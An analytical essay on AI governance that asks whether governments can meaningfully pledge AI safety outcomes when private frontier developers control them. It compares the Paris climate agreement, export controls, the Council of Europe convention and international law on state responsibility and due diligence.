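# Can states meaningfully pledge AI outcomes that private companies control?

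## State pledges on AI and the companies that decide the outcomes

A state pledge is a government's public commitment to other governments about something it will do or bring about. Governments make such pledges on trade, weapons and greenhouse gases, and in recent years have started making them on artificial intelligence. The AI pledges mostly concern the most capable general-purpose models and their dangers, such as helping cyber-attackers or weapon-makers, or escaping human control. Several writers want states to follow the model of the Paris Agreement, under which each government chooses its own climate pledge.

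Governments build very few of the AI models that their pledges cover. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, choose what to build, how to test it and when to release it. A government that pledges an outcome may therefore be pledging something that a company will decide.

### How pledge and review works

Diplomats call the Paris method pledge and review: each state sets its own pledge, reports on it and submits it to review at intervals. The rules stand in the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, the treaty that states concluded in December 2015 under the United Nations climate convention (the UNFCCC). States came to it after a failure. They had tried for 20 years to negotiate legally binding emission targets, as *The structure of the climate debate* (2016) recounts, and in Paris they dropped the idea and let every country write its own target.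 The cycle runs like this:

1. Each party sets a target, its nationally determined contribution, and a secretariat enters it in a public registry. Other states do not negotiate the number.
2. The party must then pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" the target. The duty attaches to the measures. The target itself is something the party "intends to achieve".
3. The party reports. It owes a national inventory of emissions, compiled with agreed methods, and the information that others need to track its progress.
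4. Technical experts review the report and point out where the party could improve, and the party joins a discussion of its progress with the other states. A compliance committee exists too, but the treaty makes it "non-adversarial and non-punitive".
5. Every five years the party pledges again, and the new pledge must go beyond the last one. A collective review, the global stocktake, took place first in 2023 and recurs every five years to inform the next round.

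No step in the Paris Agreement's process carries a penalty, so embarrassment is the only pressure on states to keep their pledges. A party may also leave on one year's notice once the treaty has been in force for it for three years. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, an essay last updated in February 2025, credits this design with attracting over 190 parties but also describes its weaknesses. Some states set targets they cannot reach. Others promise too little because they expect no consequences, and governments hesitate to criticise one another for fear of drawing attention to their own shortfalls.

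Climate pledges, like AI pledges, depend on private decisions, because governments do not own most of the cars, farms and factories whose emissions they pledge to cut. This is tolerable because the wording legally commits governments to taking measures rather than achieving a result, and because the inventory counts a country's emissions whoever emits them. An AI agreement could copy the wording, but it would have no comparable inventory because nobody has agreed on an AI equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide.

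### Proposals for an AI version

In August 2026, Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, made the most direct case for modelling an AI agreement on the Paris climate agreement. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, she praises the Paris treaty's voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad participation, and draws on nuclear non-proliferation to argue that states that do not trust each other also need testing, limits and verification. Her agreement would contain common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reports, shared evaluation standards, protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), rules for sensitive sectors and independent testing of dangerous systems.

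Governments can write the definitions and thresholds on that list. Most of the rest happens inside companies, which hold the weights, are often the first to learn of an incident, and must cooperate if testers are to examine a model before release. Palacio recognizes the problem but answers it in one sentence: "State action would be accompanied by responsibilities for corporations." She does not explain whether companies would sign the agreement or have duties under national law. It is also unclear whether, "when commitments are ignored", her political bodies would punish the company responsible or the state that pledged on its behalf.

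The Harvard International Review essay is less enthusiastic about the analogy. It focuses on whether rival governments would join, and reports that most experts who compare the two fields would rather create a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than a treaty. The essay describes states as setting the targets, missing them and suffering the reputational damage. It mentions companies only in passing, for instance when it notes criticism of the Council of Europe's AI convention for its exceptions for private activities. It does not address how a state would get a developer to deliver a pledged outcome.

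*After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) draws almost the opposite lesson from the climate conferences. Jared Perlo, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the Paris Agreement "a meager pact" that took 21 years of conferences to reach. He points to the first conference, in 1995, where governments agreed to seek binding commitments before the science had settled, and he wants the AI summits to likewise open talks on binding, enforceable agreements. He also notes that advanced computing is concentrated in a few countries, which had no parallel in the climate talks. But he discusses leaders, policymakers and nations, not the firms that would have to comply.

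A binding text would not fill that gap by itself. *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, an October 2026 study of international AI instruments, observes that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is addressed to governments and leaves private actors such as technology companies with "ethical guidance". It states that most international law works the same way.

 

A binding duty on a state still leaves the state to find some way of moving the company.

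Something like pledge and review already exists for AI on a small scale. On 16 November 2026, the hosts of the COP31 climate conference and the UN's telecommunications agency launched the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, which covers AI's energy and resource use and its value for climate policy. Governments and companies endorse it through separate annexes, according to The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026), and take stock at each climate conference until 2030. The pledge creates no new obligations.

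### Who makes frontier AI

The *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has the best current count of who builds advanced models. It lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which industry produced 87 (91.6%). Universities produced one on their own and five together with companies, and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The United States had 50 notable models, China 30 and South Korea 5, while the United Kingdom, France and Canada had one each. The count uses a dataset that the research organisation Epoch AI picks by hand, choosing models for technical advance, historical importance or citations, so it is not a complete census. "Notable" is also a wider category than "frontier". Universities probably have a smaller share of frontier models, since the models that took the most computing power to train come from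 industry.

Ownership of AI supercomputers has also shifted toward companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), also from Epoch AI, puts companies' share of total performance at under 40% in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and systems with mixed ownership or substantial state funding make up the rest. Companies publish less about their systems than public owners do, so the true shift may be larger. However, a public body without a supercomputer can often rent time on a private one.

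A newer, slightly different figure measures who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, "China" means chips that Chinese companies bought, not chips that the Chinese government owns.

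A climate ministry can estimate national emissions from fuel sales and similar records, but an AI ministry would have to ask developers for its data. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. A state without a legal right to that information could report to other states only what its companies chose to tell it.

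Governments own and operate nuclear weapons, which the speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed AI treaty, concedes is a key difference from AI. A government that promises to dismantle warheads can order its own forces to do it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent and know-how behind advanced models, so even harsh restrictions would leave gaps. They still offer several precedents for addressing private conduct, including the Outer Space Treaty, which holds countries responsible for what their companies do in space and so gives governments a reason to control them.

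In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Simon Chesterman (2026), a law professor at the National University of Singapore, reviews a 600-page book by Matthijs Maas on the global governance of AI and objects to its use of "we", which he finds more than 400 times. He thinks the word hides who holds power. States can still regulate markets and control strategic inputs, but private firms make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it.

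Chesterman's best evidence is the wording of the 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which UN member states committed to making their digital laws comply with international law but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. One example in a review essay cannot establish how much power has shifted from states to companies, and Chesterman does not measure the shift. The example is still very useful for reading pledges, because it shows governments promising what they control and only asking companies to do the rest.

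The same split appears in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. Only the developers promise mechanisms to shut down their models. Elsewhere, the signatories write "We commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" without specifying whether governments or companies will ensure compliance.

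### Two faults in a pledge

Private control can spoil a state pledge in two separate ways, and a drafter needs to check for each.

The first fault is claiming credit for what companies were already doing. For example, a government could pledge that by 2030 more of its companies' models will be available only through controlled access, change nothing and report success, because companies were already moving that way. Stanford HAI reports that access through an API, an interface to a model that stays on the developer's servers, was the most common form of release in 2025, at 45 of 95 notable models, and that API-only releases have risen steadily since 2020. Jill McArdle of the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels made a similar complaint about the Antalya pledge, which she fears could become a green label that justifies the status quo.

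A Paris-style review would probably miss this problem. Reviewers under the climate treaty examine whether a party has implemented and achieved its contribution, and this government has achieved its own. To detect the problem, they would need an estimate of what the companies would have done if the state had not acted.

The second fault is promising something the government cannot bring about. For example, a government might pledge that state evaluators will examine every frontier model before its public release, while its own rules let developers refuse. The United States would be close to that position if it made such a pledge under its current framework. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order allows developers to give the government up to 30 days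 of access before a release, but expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Unless Congress changed that, the pledge would hold only as long as every developer cooperated.

Most other governments have even weaker means of keeping such pledges. None of the nine that signed the Paris declaration has jurisdiction over a training run inside the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are based. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American government did not sign. If the nine had promised the shutdown mechanisms themselves, they would have been relying on the companies' goodwill or on threats to restrict access to their own markets.

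A state can also lose the means to keep a pledge before the pledge is reviewed. Chesterman gives the example of the American controls on exporting the weights of certain advanced models, which the Biden administration adopted in January 2025. The next administration declined to enforce the rule that contained them and moved to rescind it, though it kept and adapted the controls on advanced chips. Another government that had based a five-year pledge on the weight controls would have lost that basis within months.

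The faults resemble two that the Harvard International Review essay found in climate pledges, promising too little and promising the infeasible. A climate target can have either fault even where a government has full control. Here the faults arise because a company controls the outcome, and one pledge can have both at different times. Suppose a government adopts its developers' current testing practice as a national pledge but passes no law to back it. In the first years it reports success that it did not produce. If a developer then drops the practice to release a model sooner, the government has broken its word to other states and has no means of repairing the breach.

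## Finding out who controls the promised outcome

A drafter can catch both faults before anyone signs by working out who would have to act for the pledge to come true. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Does the state perform the act itself? Soldiers, diplomats and inspectors act on a government's orders, so a pledge about what they do is a pledge about the state's own conduct.
2. If someone else performs it, does the state hold a legal power today to compel the act or block it? The drafter should be able to name the law, the office that applies it and the companies within its reach. A bill before parliament does not count. Compelling and blocking are also different powers: a government may be able to keep a product off its market and still have no way of making a company run a test.
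3. Can the state observe whether the act happened? A government that learns of a breach from the newspapers cannot report on its pledge. Other states need some view of the act too, and that is usually harder to arrange.
4. Would the state use the power? Past use is the best evidence, followed by what leaders say and what using the power would cost them.

The first three questions have factual answers. The fourth calls for a forecast, and a government will seldom want to write that forecast down.

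### Six sample pledges

The table answers the questions for the United States at the end of 2026, because it has the most developers of advanced models.

| Sample pledge | Does the state perform the act? | Does it hold a legal power today? | Can it observe the act? | Would it use the power? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep humans in control of military decisions | Yes, through its armed forces | Yes, by giving orders | Yes in its own forces, hardly at all in a rival's | Its leaders say so, but have published no terms |
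| Warn another state of a serious AI incident | It sends the warning, but a company often holds the facts | Over the message, yes; over the company's report, only in part | Only if the company tells it or the damage shows | Probably |
| Test every frontier model before release | It can run tests if the company hands over the model | It has no general power to demand a model, but has blocked access to two | It sees the releases, but may miss a version that testers never had | It has preferred voluntary access |
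| Limit training compute | No | No law caps compute at home; export licences restrict it abroad | Poorly: data centres are visible, training runs are not | No sign of it |
| Pause frontier training | No | No clear power over training | Poorly, for the same reason | No, on the president's own statements |
| Keep national "leadership" in AI | No, companies and their foreign rivals decide it | None that could guarantee it | Nobody has agreed on a measure | Yes, but effort does not settle the result |

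The United States can promise to communicate with China about AI incidents, and the two countries agreed in September to set up a safety channel, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But whether the United States has an incident to warn China about depends on what a developer has told it.

The blocked models in the testing row were Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The episode shows that the government can stop people using a model, but not that it can stop a company training one, which the last two compute pledges would require. The administration also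 does not want to slow the building of computing capacity. After his November trip to Asia, Trump said he would keep pushing for data centres, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Politicians pledge "leadership" in AI more readily than any other outcome, but no state controls it, because it depends on how a country compares with its rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the United States is "obviously" ahead. Xi Jinping told Chinese officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. The two countries cannot both lead, and their relative position can shift quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article (Abiri, 2025), reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

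### A state promising its own conduct

Of the six, only the military pledge passes the first question outright, and the two largest AI powers have recently made a version of it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, also quotes a narrower version from the same interview: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

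A single drone that picks its own target would breach the first pledge but might not breach the second, since one drone strike is hardly a major operation.

No document establishes which version the leaders meant. VOA reports that none of the written statements after the talks included the agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave yet another version, cited by Rediff (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". This is only Xi's proposal, and it also covers civilian AI. Trump announced "joint guardrails" without explaining what they would contain, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply.

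Both men control the promised outcome, because they command the armed forces that would have to comply and need no company's permission to keep a human in the decision. A developer can refuse a contract, but the armed forces choose whether a person approves a strike. American companies have tried to influence that choice and failed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that the military not use the company's Claude model for lethal decisions, as Chesterman notes. SAN's *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after historic Trump administration order* reports that the military then blacklisted the company.

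The answers to the third and fourth questions are weak. An outsider cannot tell from a missile's flight whether an officer weighed the decision or simply followed the software's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. He also warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. The American military is also expanding its use of AI. Frudd (2026) notes in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the Secretary of War announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and that Congress has not passed two Senate bills on human responsibility in military AI.

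So a state can control an outcome completely and still promise very little. To turn the Shenzhen understanding into a usable pledge, the two governments would have to write it down, define what counts as a major operation and specify what the human must do, such as approve each target or only have the authority to call off an attack. The text should be clear enough for an officer to know whether he has broken it.

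### How the answers differ between states

Testing before release is a good pledge to compare across countries, because the answer to the second question differs in almost every one.

The US government mostly asks AI developers to act rather than requiring them to. The June executive order is voluntary for developers, as is the White House accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. Washington differs from other governments because the leading developers are American companies, so Congress could turn these requests into legal requirements.

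China already requires companies to file their algorithms with the authorities and go through a security assessment before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. Beijing could therefore promise that the state will check these services before launch, though its checks cover political content as well as safety.

The European Union has few developers of advanced models but the broadest AI law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market. The European Commission can evaluate such a model and, where necessary, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. These powers let the EU make promises about its own market, but it cannot promise that a developer in California will not train a model or will withhold it from customers in Brazil.

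Britain has capable testers, but no statute obliges developers to give them models. Its AI Security Institute was among the bodies that spent the weeks before Fable 5's launch attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic agreed to that work. If developers stopped agreeing, Britain could fail to meet a pledge to test frontier models without any decision by its own government.

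Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make much of the hardware needed for frontier training, including chips, memory and the machines that print chips. None of them can force an American or Chinese developer to submit a model for testing, but they can refuse to export, which gives them some control over compute that Britain lacks. That power shrinks if customers find another supplier. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington was willing to license, as it tried to build its own.

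Most states have no frontier developer and no such supplier. They control their armed forces, their purchases and access to their markets, which may be small. A pledge by one of them to pause frontier training would be easy to keep but would change nothing, because nobody is training a frontier model there. A pledge not to host such training would mean a little more if a foreign company might otherwise have come, but even then the US government may be the one to decide whether the company can build there. Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, and the June order had already shown that the US Commerce Department could take two models away from users everywhere with one letter.

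### The claim that China controls its developers

The evidence supports part of what people who write about AI agreements often assume, which is that private control is a Western problem because the Chinese Communist Party can tell its companies what to do. If they are right, a Chinese pledge would be worth more than an American one on the same subject.

Licensing rules are the natural place to look for who controls an AI outcome. In 2023, China's regulators drafted rules for generative AI that would have required every service to get a licence in advance. The final version, that July, dropped this blanket requirement and a clause that demanded an unrealistic standard of accuracy. Abiri considers these the only substantive relaxations. The final rules kept the filings, the security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". But they apply to products for the public, so they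 don't cover models that a company trains and keeps for its own use, which worry many people who want limits on frontier training.

Ownership is mixed evidence of who controls the outcome. Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not state enterprises, but state-backed funds have bought stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, with a seat on the board. Those subsidiaries handle media services, so the stakes are better evidence of who controls content than of who decides on a training run.

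The state has also shown that it can redirect private companies without owning them. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that Beijing used its enforcement campaign against internet platforms to push big technology companies towards core technologies such as AI. Zhang describes Beijing's approach to AI as strategically lenient, because light regulation gives Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The government therefore seems able to intervene but mostly chooses not to.

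It is hard to know what Chinese executives would do without government pressure. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that, unlike some of their American counterparts, they have generally not called for slower development as a safety measure. They may agree with the government, or they may see nothing to gain by contradicting it. The low H200 orders are similarly ambiguous, since Beijing may have discouraged them or the buyers may have decided on their own. Abiri concedes that policy deliberations in Beijing are opaque and that scholars have to infer intent from public messages and successive revisions of the rules.

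On balance, the claim holds for what Chinese companies offer to the public, and it is plausible but unproven for what they train. Strong government control would also make a Chinese pledge harder to judge in one respect, because when a government can steer companies through private conversations, foreign reviewers have no statute or licence to inspect and cannot easily tell whether a company made its own decision or followed an instruction.

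### "We cannot" and "we will not"

An objection to the whole exercise is that the table's entries denying a legal power describe only current law, which states can change. A government can license developers, requisition their computers or nationalise the companies. On this view, a state with its own frontier developers that says "we cannot promise that" has chosen not to have the power, and other governments have no reason to accept the excuse.

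The June order is the strongest evidence in the record for this objection. The administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed, according to Axios, as relayed by SAN. It then turned to export controls, which the government had never before enforced against access to an AI model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration "effectively established a licensing regime" by doing this. In May, a careful lawyer might well have told a foreign diplomat that Washington could not take an American model off the market.

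However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal authority for the order "novel and uncertain". Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but a person who types a question and reads the reply never sees the model's weights or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules. The company Legion Legaltech sued on similar grounds on 23 June.

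Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk. The Harvard essay doubts that this is enough, because people can also reverse-engineer source code from finished software, yet the rules do not count handing over finished software as a release of technology. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that members thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

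A power can therefore work when it is first used and fail in court a year later, which matters for a pledge meant to last five years. Presidents and ministers also negotiate pledges while controlling only part of the state. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who says "I cannot license AI developers" may be telling the truth even though the United States plainly could if Congress passed a law. Rozenshtein wants Congress to pass one, with real standards and a defined process. Constitutional rights to free speech and property would limit such a law but would not rule out licensing in general.

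Company influence is a weaker excuse. Abiri reports that in 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership in place of what it saw as a burdensome patchwork of state laws, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. The House of Representatives then voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. Lobbying on this scale can make a government unwilling to act, but it does not take away its power to act. The companies also don't all want the same thing on every question. Anthropic objected to the June order but said in the same statement that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

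Fear of falling behind explains more. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" to describe governments that give up safety rules because they believe any delay hands the lead to a rival, and that refuse strict limits at home unless the rival accepts similar ones. He thinks the belief is wrong, partly because leads vanish too quickly for speed to bring a lasting advantage. But short leads can also make the fear reasonable, because a government that slows down alone may lose its lead within months if its rival is only months behind.

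Governments can be the obstacle even when companies say they support an outcome, as happened in September 2026. Amodei called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they advance their models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Trump told Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the whole safety scare was "a hoax". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, as Xinhua reported in *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Agreeing in public did not mean the three companies would slow down, and Amodei's support for strict chip controls on China gave Beijing a reason for suspicion, but neither government could blame its companies for the refusal.

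Beijing has used both excuses. The ministry called AI development a general trend that nobody can stop, according to *Китай слідом за Трампом не підтримує сповільнення розвитку ШІ*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна that relays NBC News. In December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said at a Hong Kong forum that "we should not impose restrictions that hinder AI development", as Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Gao's "should not" is more candid, because a state that supervises its AI companies as closely as China does has some control over the trend.

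The objection is right about a pause in the two countries that could impose one, and largely right about testing in the United States. It is wrong about Kenya or Portugal, whose parliaments cannot legislate for a laboratory in San Francisco. A drafter should accept "we cannot" where the obstacle is jurisdiction or a constitutional limit. If an executive blames its legislature, the drafter should ask what bill it intends to propose. If a state refuses because it fears a rival, a reciprocal pledge could remove the reason for refusing.

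Such refusals can also soften quickly, so any answer to the fourth question needs a date. Two months after the "hoax" remark, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

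## Choosing between promising a result and promising conduct

Once a drafter knows who controls an outcome, they must decide what to promise about it. A result pledge promises that a stated outcome will occur, whoever has to bring it about, such as "no untested frontier model will reach our citizens". A conduct pledge promises that the state will take stated steps, whatever outcome follows, such as "we will pass a law against selling untested models". Courts have used much the same distinction in disputes about river pollution, the storming of an embassy and genocide. In all three, someone other than the accused state had done or threatened the harm, and AI pledges raise the same difficulty.

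### When a company's act counts as the state's

International law does not normally treat a company's act as the act of its home state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, including its parliament, courts and ministers. It is responsible for the conduct of private parties only in special situations, for example when they exercise governmental powers granted by law, when they act on the state's instructions or under its control, or when the state later adopts their conduct as its own. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, regards many of them as reflecting customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally.

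If an American company releases a dangerous model, the release does not count as an act of the United States, even if the company enjoys tax breaks and sells to the Pentagon. But if Beijing privately instructed a Chinese laboratory to release a model, the release would count as China's act, although another government would have to prove that Beijing gave the instruction.

The Court's 1980 judgment on the American embassy in Tehran illustrates this. Militants had seized the building and its staff in November 1979. The Court did not treat the seizure as Iran's own act, but it found that Iran, by standing aside, had broken its duty to protect the embassy. Once Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to prolong it, the militants' conduct became an act of the state. A state does not adopt private conduct merely by approving of it, however. A government that lists its developers' safety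 tests in a report to other states has probably not adopted the developers' conduct, so it can take credit for the tests without becoming responsible for what the developers do wrong.

Iran's failure to protect the US embassy is the more useful half of the Tehran hostages case for AI. The International Court of Justice applied the same reasoning in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Some states had argued that they were not responsible for private companies' emissions. The Court answered that the emissions did not need to be attributed to them, because states have a duty to regulate private emitters, and a state that neglects this duty breaks the law through its own inaction.

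### What due diligence asks of a state

Due diligence is a state's duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm by private actors under its jurisdiction. In its 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice said that a state must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent genocide but need not succeed. What is reasonable depends on the facts, and Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, lists six that matter, including the state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source and the severity of the possible harm.

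Foreseeability comes first, because a state can hardly prevent a harm it had no reason to expect. But ignorance does not always excuse a state. The International Court of Justice requires states to look for the scientific information they need, and it agrees with the law-of-the-sea tribunal that a state may not disregard "plausible indications" of a risk. States must also do more when the harm is likelier or graver. In the climate opinion, the Court called the standard "stringent", partly because the science is beyond dispute. No such consensus exists about the gravest risks from AI, so a court would probably require less of states in preventing them. It might still fault a government that hosted frontier developers but employed nobody who could evaluate their models.

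A state's capacity determines how much it must do about what it knows. The Court expects more of rich states, and more of any state as it grows richer, but it does not accept limited means as a reason for undue delay or a general exemption. Besson lists control over the source separately, which matters a great deal for AI because Portugal's diligence covers only the use of AI in Portugal, while the United States' also covers the laboratories where companies train the models.

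The measures must form a working system of legislation, administrative procedures, enforcement and official monitoring. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the Court also held that a state has not exercised due diligence if it skips an impact assessment for a project that may seriously harm its neighbour. States must sometimes notify and consult the neighbour as well. For AI, the nearest equivalents would be a law on frontier developers, an office with enough staff to enforce it, a risk assessment before a dangerous release and a warning to other governments.

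### Four texts and the duties they create

The International Court of Justice found a different duty in each of the two sentences of the Paris Agreement's Article 4(2). The first requires states to prepare and file national targets. The Court calls this an obligation of result, so a party that files nothing has broken the treaty. The second requires states to pursue domestic measures, which is an obligation of conduct. A state breaks the treaty if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, but not merely by missing its target.

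Some states had told the Court that they alone could decide the content of their targets, and that the second sentence did not bind them. The Court rejected both arguments. It said that targets must reflect a party's highest possible ambition, and that measures must be "reasonably capable" of achieving them. It also said the duty covers measures on private activity. Lavanya Rajamani, an international lawyer at Oxford, argues that this reading strengthened the obligations in their content, language and precision, and contrasts those gains with the position on oversight and review. The Agreement's own compliance committee cannot rule that a state is responsible for a breach.

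The opinion does not bind states, but they usually accept such opinions as final, according to the textbook chapter *The ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States*. The judges adopted this opinion unanimously. Leaving the treaty also does not free a state from every duty. Customary law still binds the United States after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025).

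The Court's terms can mislead a drafter here. The Court classes a duty to adopt a national policy as an obligation of result, because the state has to produce the policy. With respect to AI, a promise to pass a law is a conduct pledge, since it leaves open what companies will do. But a lawyer would hold the state to it strictly, because the law either exists or it does not. Reviewers have no such test for a promise to "make every effort".

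Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) goes further than the Paris text. It makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, whether government agencies or private companies carry them out, and requires the appropriate state to authorise and continually supervise the private ones. This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for states, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies in. The duty to authorise is easy to check by seeing whether a satellite operator has a licence. The responsibility is closer to a promise of a result, since careful supervision does not obviously excuse a state whose company breaks the treaty anyway. Lawyers still disagree about how far this responsibility extends and which activities count as a country's own.

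An AI treaty could copy the clause, which Klyman and Piliero include among their precedents. Governments would then have to decide which state is the appropriate one when a Californian company trains a model in Norway and sells it in Brazil. Training runs are also harder to observe than rocket launches, which take place in plain view at a few known sites.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, concluded by European and other governments in 2024, binds states less tightly. They must apply its rules to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose and file a declaration of how it will do so. It can apply the convention's rules to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can amend the declaration later. Reviewers can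 easily check that the declaration exists, but whether a state has addressed the risks is largely a matter of opinion. The convention also mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, which would cover much of frontier training. Article 16(4) is weaker still. It requires states to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses, so a state can comply by considering a ban and deciding against it.

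States have promised even less in UN texts on AI. In the Global Digital Compact, their promise about their own laws is a political pledge of conduct. They also called on technology companies to respect human rights, but this creates no duty for anyone, because states had only to make the call, which they did by adopting the text. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes how the UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights similarly gave companies a "responsibility to respect" those rights without making it a legal obligation. A drafter who wants companies to act needs wording that binds the state to make them do so.

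### Whether states already owe a duty to regulate dangerous AI

Druzin and colleagues, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, think that states already have such a duty, even without a pledge. They start from the precautionary principle, which says that states should not postpone action against serious or irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. The principle began in environmental law, but they argue that it now applies generally, since treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety use it too. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but few put the chance at zero, and in their view the principle exists for exactly this kind of situation.

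The second half of the argument rests on human rights law, which requires states to protect the right to life against private actors and natural hazards as well as their own officials. The UN Human Rights Committee requires due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats", and holds that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. In a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, it considered threats from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes, and expects states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of such sites. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states have the same duty for AI, whoever develops it, and that this duty matters more because human rights law places no direct obligation on the companies.

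They report most of the objections themselves. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst limited the principle to the environment. The International Court of Justice has since supported their argument in one respect, by calling the precautionary approach an integral part of due diligence in its climate opinion. But the Court was discussing environmental harm, so the opinion does not extend the principle to AI.

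Lawyers also dispute what the precautionary principle does where it applies. On a weaker reading, it permits precautionary regulation without requiring it, which would help a government defend an AI ban in a trade dispute but would not entitle other states to demand one. In cases on protecting individuals, the European Court of Human Rights has asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to life. Druzin and colleagues answer that this test suits police protection of a threatened person, and that bodies dealing with wider dangers have moved past it. Yet most of the cases they cite concern dangers that engineers and scientists understand well, such as rubbish tips and rising seas. Their argument is therefore stronger for AI hazards that governments can already test, such as help with cyber-attacks, than for extinction, the risk they most want it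 to cover.

Critics of precaution object on policy grounds. The law professor John McGinnis, for instance, sets AI's certain benefits against speculative risks. These critics use Cass Sunstein's attack on the precautionary principle, but the authors reply that Sunstein himself accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a fair answer on policy, but it does not show what the law requires.

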